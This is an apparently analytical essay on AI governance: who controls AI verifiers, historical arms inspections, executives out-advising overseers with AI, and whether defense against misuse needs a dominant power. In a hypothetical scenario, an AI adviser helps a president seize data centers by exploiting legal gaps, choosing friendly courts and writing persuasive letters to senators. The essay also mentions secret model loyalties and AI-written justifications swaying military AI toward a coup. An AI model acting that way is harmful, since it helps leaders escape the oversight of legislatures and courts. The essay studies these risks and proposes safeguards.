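The people who train the verifier will decide a good deal of what "weapons research" means, because the term is vague. A study of baseball suggests that even a much more precise definition leaves room for this. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) followed Major League Baseball's attempt to automate the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike if the batter doesn't swing. The rulebook defines the zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and kneecaps, but the league took seven years to settle on a system, and the version it tried in the major league in 2025 enforced a different zone. Wang and colleagues conclude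 that such technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it.

An official who chooses whom to inspect can be unfair even if all his reports are true. Suppose the governing party and the opposition run the same number of computing jobs and break the widened ban equally often. If he inspects 90% of the opposition's jobs and 10% of the governing party's, he will find nine times as many violations by the opposition.

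The person who receives the alerts may do the most harm by keeping quiet. Even if an alert shows only that a general's staff broke the ban, the recipient can blackmail the general by offering to ignore it in return for support.

Whoever imposes the penalties can ruin an opponent before anyone examines the evidence, for example by cutting off a newspaper's access to computing, and can let a friend off with a warning. They may even be able to punish people without a genuine alert from the verifier, in which case giving the other four powers to honest people would offer little protection.

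### When almost nobody gets away with it

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that no agency can pursue every technical violation, so discretion over which ones to pursue may be a practical necessity. But the paper also calls this discretion a "deep structural vulnerability", because officials can use it selectively. AI could make violations so easy to detect that agencies would largely no longer need this discretion.

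*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents discover and penalize even the most minor infractions. One risk is that nobody could resist an unjust law through civil disobedience. Another is that the government would punish people before they could challenge the law in court. In the example, a group campaigning to repeal the widened ban might well want to keep its messages secret, which the ban now prohibits.

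Officials also overlook some offenses for good reasons. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier debate among legal scholars about a device that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. The device would save many lives, but it might stop someone from driving an injured child to the hospital, a case in which a police officer could make an exception.

But discretion has protected many people who didn't deserve it. A minister's brother who runs a banned laboratory can bribe an inspector, or have the minister telephone the inspector's boss. Neither would help him against a verifier that automatically checked every data center. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, large-scale cooperation requires predictable and uniform rules that bind the state as well as its citizens. When weapons could kill millions, society seems to gain little by letting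 a few offenders escape detection.

Near-complete enforcement therefore seems good for a narrow ban on catastrophic weapons and bad for the widened ban, but the same verifier can enforce both. A government that wanted to suppress secret messages may now need only a software update, whereas before it would have needed many more police officers, some of whom might have objected.

Detecting every offender doesn't remove discretion if the courts can try only some of them. Suppose 200,000 people break the widened ban each year, 500 of them activists, and the courts can handle 2,000 cases. If the police caught offenders at random, they would prosecute about five activists. With a complete list of offenders, they could prosecute all 500 along with 1,500 other people, which would make the policy look impartial. Police have always been able to single out activists, but without such a list they had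 to find evidence against each one.

Automatic enforcement would restrain the powerful only if the verifier also checked the government's own data centers. A government that exempted its army and intelligence agencies would leave unchecked some of the people most able to do banned weapons research.

### Who has inspected whom

Rival countries had to decide who should inspect them long before AI. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, April 2026) studied 31 of their agreements, using a database kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The agreements contain 99 verified compliance mechanisms, which are arrangements for checking that the parties keep their word. The paper sorted the mechanisms by who did the inspecting and by whether the agreement had two parties or more than two.

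The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%), but in only 53% of the multilateral ones. Bodies created by the treaty ran another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and existing outside bodies ran 21%. These bodies handled 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which investigate suspected cheating, although they ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer a plausible explanation based on the same database. Two countries can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds of such inspections would be very hard to coordinate. Findings from a neutral secretariat are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Their example of mutual inspection is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile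 factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Neutral inspectors don't guarantee strict inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. The three highest scores, from about 54 to 59, went to treaties between Washington and Moscow. Each government had the incentive and the power to demand rigorous checks on the other. Multilateral agreements had weaker verification, even when they covered equally dangerous weapons. The ranking depends partly on the weights the team gave to features such as depth of access.

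All three studies came out of a two-day research event. They mostly show what governments were willing to sign, and they can't show how often a party abused its inspections. The bilateral results also depend on each side being able to inspect the other, as when Moscow could inspect Utah in return. Many people affected by an AI verifier won't have that ability, including the dissidents in the example, who can't inspect the police.

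### The inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. It relied on experts lent by governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iraq secretly imported missile parts and hid laboratories underground and in civilian factories while the inspectors were in the country.

UNSCOM eventually monitored more than 300 sites with video cameras. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the footage to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM hadn't authorized this and got nothing from it. One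 inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. An American official said Washington hadn't wanted to rely on a multinational body that might not keep operating in the same way.

Gellman based this on documents and anonymous officials, and the US government refused to confirm or deny it. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, didn't believe it. He said Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But he later accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections for their own purposes, such as locating Saddam Hussein, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

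Another eavesdropping operation is better established, because the Clinton administration confirmed it. At UNSCOM's request, the United States intercepted radio messages of the Iraqi security services that were hiding the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders only the relevant part of the information, and that the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. The administration replied that Iraq was to blame for using the same services to guard both its weapons and its regime. In an article reposted by the Global Policy Forum, former inspector Scott Ritter claimed that the United States had taken over the operation and shared none of the results. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied having let the United States take charge.

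If these reports are right, the United States supplied the equipment, received the information before the UN did and then helped impose the penalty. It didn't need to change the rule. A verifier that released only one bit would have kept the unrelated radio messages from Washington, but it might not have stopped the hidden antennas, because they weren't part of the system Iraq had agreed to.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory develop an AI verifier, with help from the chip company Nvidia and perhaps in collaboration with other countries. This might well be the quickest way to get a working verifier, but China would have good reason to refuse one it hadn't helped to build.

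Even an unproven accusation can make inspections harder to restore. In 2025, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament accused the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency of giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). Israel's Jerusalem Post found that some of the documents released as evidence were public records of his visits. But Iran had suspended its cooperation with the agency, and in November 2026 it was still insisting that nobody should misuse information about its nuclear program (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). By then the agency had been unable to check Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium for well over a year. Iran had other reasons to keep inspectors out, since Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

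### Dividing the powers

Several designs would make it harder for one party to hold all five powers, but most of them slow something down.

| Design | Powers it divides | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Choosing whom to inspect, receiving alerts | Small for two countries, large for many |
| Neutral secretariat | Choosing whom to inspect, receiving alerts | Slow to set up, and may need a vote before acting |
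| Several keys held by rivals | Updating the model | A rival can delay an urgent repair |
| Public rule texts | Writing the rule, since outsiders can object | Time for debate before each change |
| Expiry dates | Writing the rule, imposing penalties | Repeated votes, and gaps if a vote fails |
| Appeal | Imposing penalties | Delay, unless the penalty comes first |

After the spying reports, a UN panel advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council then replaced UNSCOM with a commission of international civil servants. Its resolution, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, also required Iraq's remaining tasks to be "clearly defined and precise", which left less room to widen them later.

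The new commission's head, Hans Blix, wanted "only one-way traffic" with intelligence agencies (IAEA Bulletin (2004)). The agencies could tell inspectors where to look but should expect nothing in return. The Institute for Science and International Security thought this would be a mistake, because an agency that never learns whether its tips were correct can't tell its good sources from its bad ones. As a compromise, an AI verifier might tell the agency only whether each tip was right and limit the number of tips.

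The draft AI treaty *Article X*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows how a secretariat can slow inspections. An executive council must approve the inspection of a suspected site by majority vote, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The accused country then has 24 hours to let them in. These rules would protect countries from harassment, but a data center can delete a lot of evidence in a day. A vote may also never happen. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that countries have tended not to request challenge inspections of a violator that has a great power as its patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, which would be faster but give more power to whoever defines "unusual".

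Giving rivals keys to the verifier involves a similar trade-off between stopping abusive updates and allowing good ones. If three keyholders each have a 10% chance of approving an abusive update, it has a 0.1% chance of getting through when all three keys are required and a 2.8% chance when only two are. But if each keyholder also has a 10% chance of blocking a good update, requiring all three keys would stop 27% of good updates, while requiring two would stop 2.8%. Blocking a repair could be serious if a cheater had just found a way to fool the current model. These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. Rival governments might, but three ministers appointed by the same president probably wouldn't.

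The effect of an expiry date depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. The Security Council planned to suspend its sanctions on Iraq for 120 days at a time. The suspension would have ended on the fifth working day after an inspector reported that Iraq wasn't cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore have vetoed any attempt to keep the suspension in place. In the running example, it would be safer for the ban on pathogen design to continue by default and for any expansion of it to lapse unless the legislature renewed it.

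Appeals needn't be slow. In baseball's chosen format, human umpires call every pitch, and a team can appeal to the machine until it has lost two appeals. In a league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this format, 38% wanted only human umpires and 8% wanted full automation. Baseball is a weak guide to weapons inspections, but limiting failed appeals is a sensible way to save time. Verification could reverse the roles, with the machine deciding first and a judge hearing appeals.

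Officials could stop a suspected pathogen project at once and hold a hearing within days, since an innocent laboratory would lose only a few days' work. They could wait for a judge's ruling before closing a newspaper or imprisoning anyone. A judge who ruled that secret messages aren't weapons could undo much of the widened ban, as long as the people who impose the penalties still obey judges.

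## What if executives have better AI advice than their overseers?

A judge can stop the misuse of a verifier only if she can work out what the government has done. Legislatures, inspectors general, regulators and company boards also need to know what the people they oversee are doing. They have always known less than those people, who control the files and employ most of the experts. But so far both sides have had human advisers, who work at roughly the same speed. If a president had a much better AI adviser than Congress, or a chief executive had a much better one than the board, the overseers might fall too far behind to do their job, even if nobody broke the law.

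### An order before breakfast

Suppose a president wants to take control of the country's largest data centers but has no clear legal authority to do it. He asks his AI adviser to find a way.

The adviser reads every emergency law still in force and the court decisions about each one. Government lawyers look for legal gaps too, but they can't compare thousands of provisions in an evening. The adviser finds an old law on electricity supplies and a newer one on cyberattacks that together arguably allow the seizure, though neither does by itself.

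The adviser then uses past rulings to estimate which courts would block the order, and drafts it so that any challenge has to start in a friendlier court. It also predicts that eight senators from the president's own party will object, and writes each of them a letter about the issues that senator cares about most. At 6 a.m. the president signs the order, which comes with a 400-page legal justification containing 1,200 citations.

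The responsible committee has six lawyers and no comparable AI. If each citation takes half an hour to check, the lawyers need 600 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of full-time work each. By then soldiers will have been guarding the data centers for more than two weeks, and giving the buildings back would cause a new disruption. The lawyers also have to judge whether the argument is sound, because accurate citations don't guarantee that.

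A court could act much sooner, because a judge can suspend an order within days without checking every citation. The adviser's predictions might also be poor, since a senator's vote can depend on private conversations that no AI system has access to. The example is therefore more convincing about speed and legal research than about predicting what opponents will do.

Even without AI, executives can already act faster than their overseers can review their decisions. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on advanced Anthropic models, and users around the world lost access within hours. The government and the company negotiated in private for eighteen days before the government fully lifted the controls. The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties asked what analysis officials had done beforehand. In an August letter, published as the Office of Senator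 Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real but objected to opaque and unpredictable decisions.

With AI, it also takes less time to produce documents that overseers have to read. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of an annual report to Congress that takes five hours of staff time with AI instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The congressional staff who check the report save no time, and the Pentagon could now write 40 such reports in the time it used to spend on one. The Pentagon has published no error rates for its AI platform, according to TNW's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, so readers can't tell how much checking the reports need.

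The president's opponents could use AI to produce paperwork too. Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025), in *AI at the Brink*, imagine a 2028 in which AI legal agents paralyze the courts with appeals and counterappeals. The delay would probably help whoever had already acted, since the soldiers would stay at the data centers while the cases were pending.

### Can AI out-argue experts?

Researchers have tested the persuasion part of this example, though not on senators. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system arguing for the proposal, without knowing which, and rated their agreement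 again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something nonpolitical.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, they raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Later, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

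The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

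AI also did better than professional fundraisers at raising real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But in a follow-up in September 2026, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

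Senators are very different from the participants, who were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake and no staff or party leaders to argue the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they acknowledge that politicians and negotiators might be more persuasive than the people they recruited. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller with participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 for those who knew less), so experienced officials might be harder to sway.

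The study is therefore weak evidence that a president's letters would win over eight senators. It is more relevant to the 400-page justification, because legislators who can't check most of the claims might still be impressed by how many there are. Fading effects also wouldn't necessarily help the committee if the vote is tomorrow.

### What each side has now

The executive branch has adopted AI quickly. According to Michael, the Pentagon's AI platform grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June, out of 3.5 million personnel. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before.

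These numbers overstate how prepared the agencies are. Nearly 60% of the projects whose stage Brookings could determine were still pilots or hadn't reached deployment. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Access to the best models was also uneven. In April 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, but CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, had no access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

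Congress has plenty of ordinary chatbots. The House bought 6,000 Microsoft Copilot licenses, and about half are in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The Senate promised every employee a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT, in addition to Copilot, according to a memo obtained by 404 Media. One person familiar with the House's operations said that if Congress didn't keep pace with the executive branch, "then we're not performing effective oversight".

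But the House version of Copilot won't criticize politicians or parties, which could be a problem for an office investigating a president. Few staff members know the rules for using AI, and nobody the Post asked could name a case where either chamber had enforced them.

Congress has been much slower to get AI that its own experts trust. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which gives members confidential and nonpartisan analysis, tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3% of the 3,000 summaries were acceptable, according to Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*. Some of those models are now old, and CRS's standards may be stricter than necessary. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps Congress use technology, argues that demanding perfect accuracy leaves expensive tools unused while the technology advances. Wilson (2026), in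 *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, adds that the House often takes more than a year to approve a new tool, and that its AI center has had no dedicated staff or funding.

Congress's support agencies are asking for small sums for AI. The Congressional Research Service wants $1.6 million a year for better models and five AI specialists, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The Library of Congress, which includes the service, has asked for a $5.4 million AI platform. The Pentagon is requesting nearly $30 billion for AI computing in the same budget year. It needs computers for designing weapons and Congress doesn't, so there's no reason to expect equal budgets, but a thousandth of the Pentagon's request would pay for the Library's platform more than five times over.

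The executive branch has a more obvious advantage with the most powerful models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes a 2026 order that called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order also put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the officials and agencies designing the arrangement, all of which belong to the executive branch.

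Congress has mostly had briefings. Its staff attended classified briefings with OpenAI and Anthropic in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives told members of one committee about Mythos the next month. A briefing can tell legislators what a model does, but they can't use a briefing to check an emergency order. Leicht worries that secrecy will make this worse, because intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the relevant knowledge and then classify the evidence others would need to judge for themselves.

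### The experts Congress gave up

Congress once had its own source of technical advice independent of the president's, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defense was too remote to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused.

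A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. Critics thought that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports, which could take more than a year, often arrived too late. The delays matter for AI oversight because such a slow office wouldn't have been much use against an order written overnight.

When Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, it lost people who could tell the Pentagon that it was wrong about a weapon. Members could still turn to the Congressional Research Service, universities and the Government Accountability Office, which later built up its own technology team. Similarly, a president wouldn't need to sabotage Congress's AI advice if legislators were unwilling to pay for any.

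### Inside a company

Directors of an AI company may be in an even weaker position than legislators. They usually work part-time, meet a few times a year and depend on reports from the chief executive's staff. The chief executive can use a new internal model months before its release, while the directors may have only the public version. If AI greatly accelerated research, the company might replace a model before the directors met to discuss it.

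OpenAI's board had trouble even without such acceleration. Helen Toner, a former director, has said the board learned about ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter. A year later the directors fired Altman, who returned within days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him but badly misjudged how other people would react. A good AI adviser might have warned the directors about that reaction, but it might also have warned Altman that they were about to act.

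A regulator outside the company is likely to know even less. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that companies didn't have to disclose what their internal models could do. A chief executive could ask such a model to predict a regulator's objections and prepare an answer to each before the first meeting.

The board could have its own access to the best internal model, with staff who answer to the directors and computing power that the chief executive can't cut off. This would cost very little compared with training the model. But the directors would need engineers willing to tell them whether the model they were getting was the best one.

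### Giving overseers the same advice

A law could entitle Congress and the courts to use any model that the president's staff use. In the example, the committee's AI might check all 1,200 citations overnight and flag 40 as doubtful. At half an hour each, the six lawyers could review those in a little over three hours and spend the rest of the day on the main argument. Equal access might help the committee more than the president, because finding a flaw in a legal argument is often easier than constructing a good one.

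But the model might flag the wrong 40, as the research service's experience suggests. The president's adviser might also have intelligence reports that the committee can't see. And the committee still has to meet and vote, while the president can sign an order alone.

Congress would need a secure system separate from the executive's. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed CIA-supplied computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogation program. If the executive also ran the committee's AI system, it could learn from the committee's questions which parts of the order looked weakest.

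More systems would give thieves more targets. If each had an independent 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 2% with one system to nearly 8% with four. This is a serious objection to giving every branch its own copy of a dangerous model, but a much weaker one if the developer keeps the model and runs it for the overseers in a sealed environment. Overseers mainly need legal and strategic advice, so their version could also refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons. Some committee aides already work with classified information under strict rules, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

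Overseers could learn things from logs of the president's conversations with his AI adviser that they couldn't learn by using the same model. The logs might show, for example, that he wanted the data centers first and looked for an emergency afterwards. But presidents need to explore bad ideas in private, if only to reject them. A president who expected his opponents to read every question might ask fewer questions or use a friend's account. It would be more reasonable to let overseers see only the part of the log about an emergency order, and only once that order takes effect. The president might still refuse to hand it over, and a court fight about executive privilege could last months.

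Developers could also train advisers to point out unlawful plans. At 8 p.m. the adviser would have told the president that he probably had no authority to seize the data centers. That might have stopped an honest president, but a dishonest one could keep rewording the plan until the warnings ceased. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders could similarly use AI to write justifications that persuade military AI systems to support a coup. The warnings would be more useful if they stayed in the log, where overseers could count them. An adviser that alerted Congress directly would be a stronger deterrent, but every false alarm would expose a private conversation. The government might also refuse to buy such an adviser, given how the Pentagon reacted to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude.

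All these remedies depend on the supplier. The Pentagon's platform and Congress both use, or plan to use, models from Google and OpenAI. If a company gave its models a secret loyalty, or just a bias against regulating AI, equal access would give both branches the same bad advice. Hackenburg and colleagues make a related point about persuasion: when everyone can use the best systems, the companies that build them gain influence by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. Congress could reduce this risk by comparing answers from several companies' models, although few companies make the best ones.

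Overseers might also know exactly what is wrong and do nothing. A legislature may support the president, and an inspector general who objects can lose the job. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that this was unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Better AI wouldn't have helped them, but it could matter more to the eight senators in the example if some were undecided. A reliable account of the order's flaws before the vote might change a few minds, and the others would have trouble claiming later that they hadn't known.

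Some people may doubt that a new law is needed, because anyone can already buy a very good public model. For legal research, they seem mostly right at present. Slow approvals, poor training and a shortage of experts hold House staff back more than lack of access to secret models does. Equal access would matter much more if companies withheld their best systems while AI research was accelerating, because a three-month delay could then amount to years of progress. Congress could pass an access law then, but it would also need people who knew how to use the models, and hiring and training them takes time.

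## Does defense against misuse require a dominant power?

Giving Congress the same AI adviser as the president would spread access within one government. It is harder to say how many governments, companies and private groups should have very capable AI. If a hundred controllers each have a system aligned with its controller, and one of them wants to start a pandemic, his system will help him. Some people conclude that a hegemon (one state, company or coalition strong enough to enforce rules on everyone else) has to prevent most others from having these systems. Others think that relying on good defenses, or on a few powers restraining one another, would be less dangerous.

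### If anyone could build the bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck, and we can't put a ball back after drawing it.

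Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Suppose you could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments to protect the secret, but some students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Nobody could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. The threat of punishment wouldn't be enough either, because a few people would destroy a city even if they died doing it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000. If each of them tried once and the police stopped 99.9%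 of the attempts, the world would still lose about eight cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. To prevent it, governments would need to be able to stop almost any individual from doing something that nearly everyone strongly opposes. He imagines every person wearing a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, while AI watches for suspicious behavior. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Somebody would also have to make every government take part, since an attacker could work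 from any country that refused.

A world government could do this. Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose emergency measures on everyone else would also be enough. He isn't recommending one. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology that captured it might never let anyone try an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and worries about relying too much on governance.

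Bostrom also argues that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball may be unsafe, because the surveillance system would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that governments could build the system early and leave most of it unused. This is probably the most troubling part of the argument for anyone worried about entrenchment, since people would have to accept an extremely powerful controller before anyone could show that they needed one.

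The LessWrong forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies similar reasoning to AI. The cost of training a system with a given level of ability keeps falling, so the longer governments let dangerous capabilities spread, the more intrusive any later controls would have to be. According to the post, one cheap weapon that nobody can defend against would make wide access fatal, even if defenses worked against every other weapon. One candidate is mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), which our immune systems might not recognize.

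The post expects the United States and China to nationalize their leading AI projects and jointly keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else. Ordinary people could still use AI, such as a superhuman medical researcher that refused to design bioweapons. They might do well even under a handful of all-powerful rulers, because giving everyone a good life would take so few resources that only a few of the rulers would need to care slightly about other people. Those few could protect everyone's welfare by threatening to use their own weapons, much as North Korea deters the United States with nuclear weapons.

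A commenter on the post replied that many people want power over others more than they want to help them. North Korea's weapons protect its rulers, and its citizens have no comparable weapons to use against them. The commenter thinks the masses gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so it is good if small groups can harm the strongest groups without being able to defeat them. The reply seems right about the rulers, whose generosity could end at any time. But its remedy is hard to accept for biological weapons, because a pandemic can't be aimed at a ruler the way a gun can and would kill the attacker's neighbors.

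### Giving everyone better defenses

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. This means speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, especially ones that people can use without trusting a central authority. Examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. Buterin thinks such technologies are also good for freedom, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful protector.

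Bostrom agrees with part of this. He has long argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, ideally so that the protective ones arrive first. But he doesn't think this would solve the problem if some kinds of destruction always remained easier than defending against them.

Some supporters of this approach are more optimistic. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, a blog post, argues that defense has usually had the advantage and will keep it. If attackers had the advantage, the post says, countries would constantly start wars to strike first, yet most times and places have been peaceful. It cites nuclear weapons as a modern technology that has kept the great powers at peace.

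This is weak evidence about misuse of AI. The blog post itself calls nuclear weapons a purely offensive tool. They have kept the peace because each government feared retaliation, but that fear wouldn't stop someone willing to die. Peace between countries also doesn't show much about what a small group could do with a weapon that only countries have had so far.

### Planning to stop everyone else

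People who want a single AI developer to protect the world sometimes talk about a "pivotal act", one action large enough to put humanity on a safer path. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) criticizes a version in which the first team to build safe and very powerful AI uses it to shut down every competing project by force. The team might wipe competitors' data, destroy their chips with tiny robots or threaten them until they give up. The argument for doing this is that unsafe AI could kill everyone, and a competitor will eventually build it if the first team lets the others continue.

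Critch, who works on AI safety, agrees with almost all of this but rejects the conclusion, because someone other than an AI developer could do the stopping. A company will probably develop surprising capabilities before its AI is powerful enough for a pivotal act, and it could show those capabilities to influential outsiders and help governments write rules. Critch wants humanity to have an emergency way to destroy hardware running out-of-control AI, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it.

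He also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Other companies would hear about it from departing employees, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and rush to get powerful AI first. The company would have to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and its leaders might wonder whether those people would turn on them too. If the plan worked, the team would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves, which is a bad state of mind for anyone holding such a weapon.

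In the comments, John Wentworth objected that governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He said a ban on dangerous AI should be much harder to get, because everyone understands plagues and gain-of-function research makes little money. He thought, without calculating it, that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react. Another commenter argued that a team that destroyed everyone's chips would immediately have every government as an enemy. It would achieve very little unless it could defeat their armies and stop them from rebuilding, in which case it would in effect be the government of the world.

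In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many states and companies could each carry out part of the change. His example is a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. One company might design the devices while several governments installed them in their own territory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of drastic measures against dangerous AI, replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused.

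Yudkowsky is right that a shared system would still involve force, but sharing it could greatly affect who can abuse it. If each government controlled the devices on its own territory, a government that suspected the others of using the network against their political opponents could switch off its part. Nobody could do that if one company ran the whole network. But a government could also switch off its part to protect its own rogue project.

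### Rivals that can sabotage each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that several great powers keep advanced AI, deter one another from seeking dominance, and all keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and small pariah states. The plan is meant to avoid both a single dominant power and unrestricted access.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any power that comes close to dominance or risks losing control of its AI. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that followed the American atomic monopoly. A rival might begin by spying and secretly tampering with a model's training. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling system or power supply, and it would fire missiles only as a last resort. Burying the data center would be a poor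 defense, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect that an American crash program to build superintelligence would provoke China rather than make it submit.

For this to stay peaceful, each side must be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, possibly with AI verifiers, and clear agreements about which actions would provoke which responses. They also recommend placing AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

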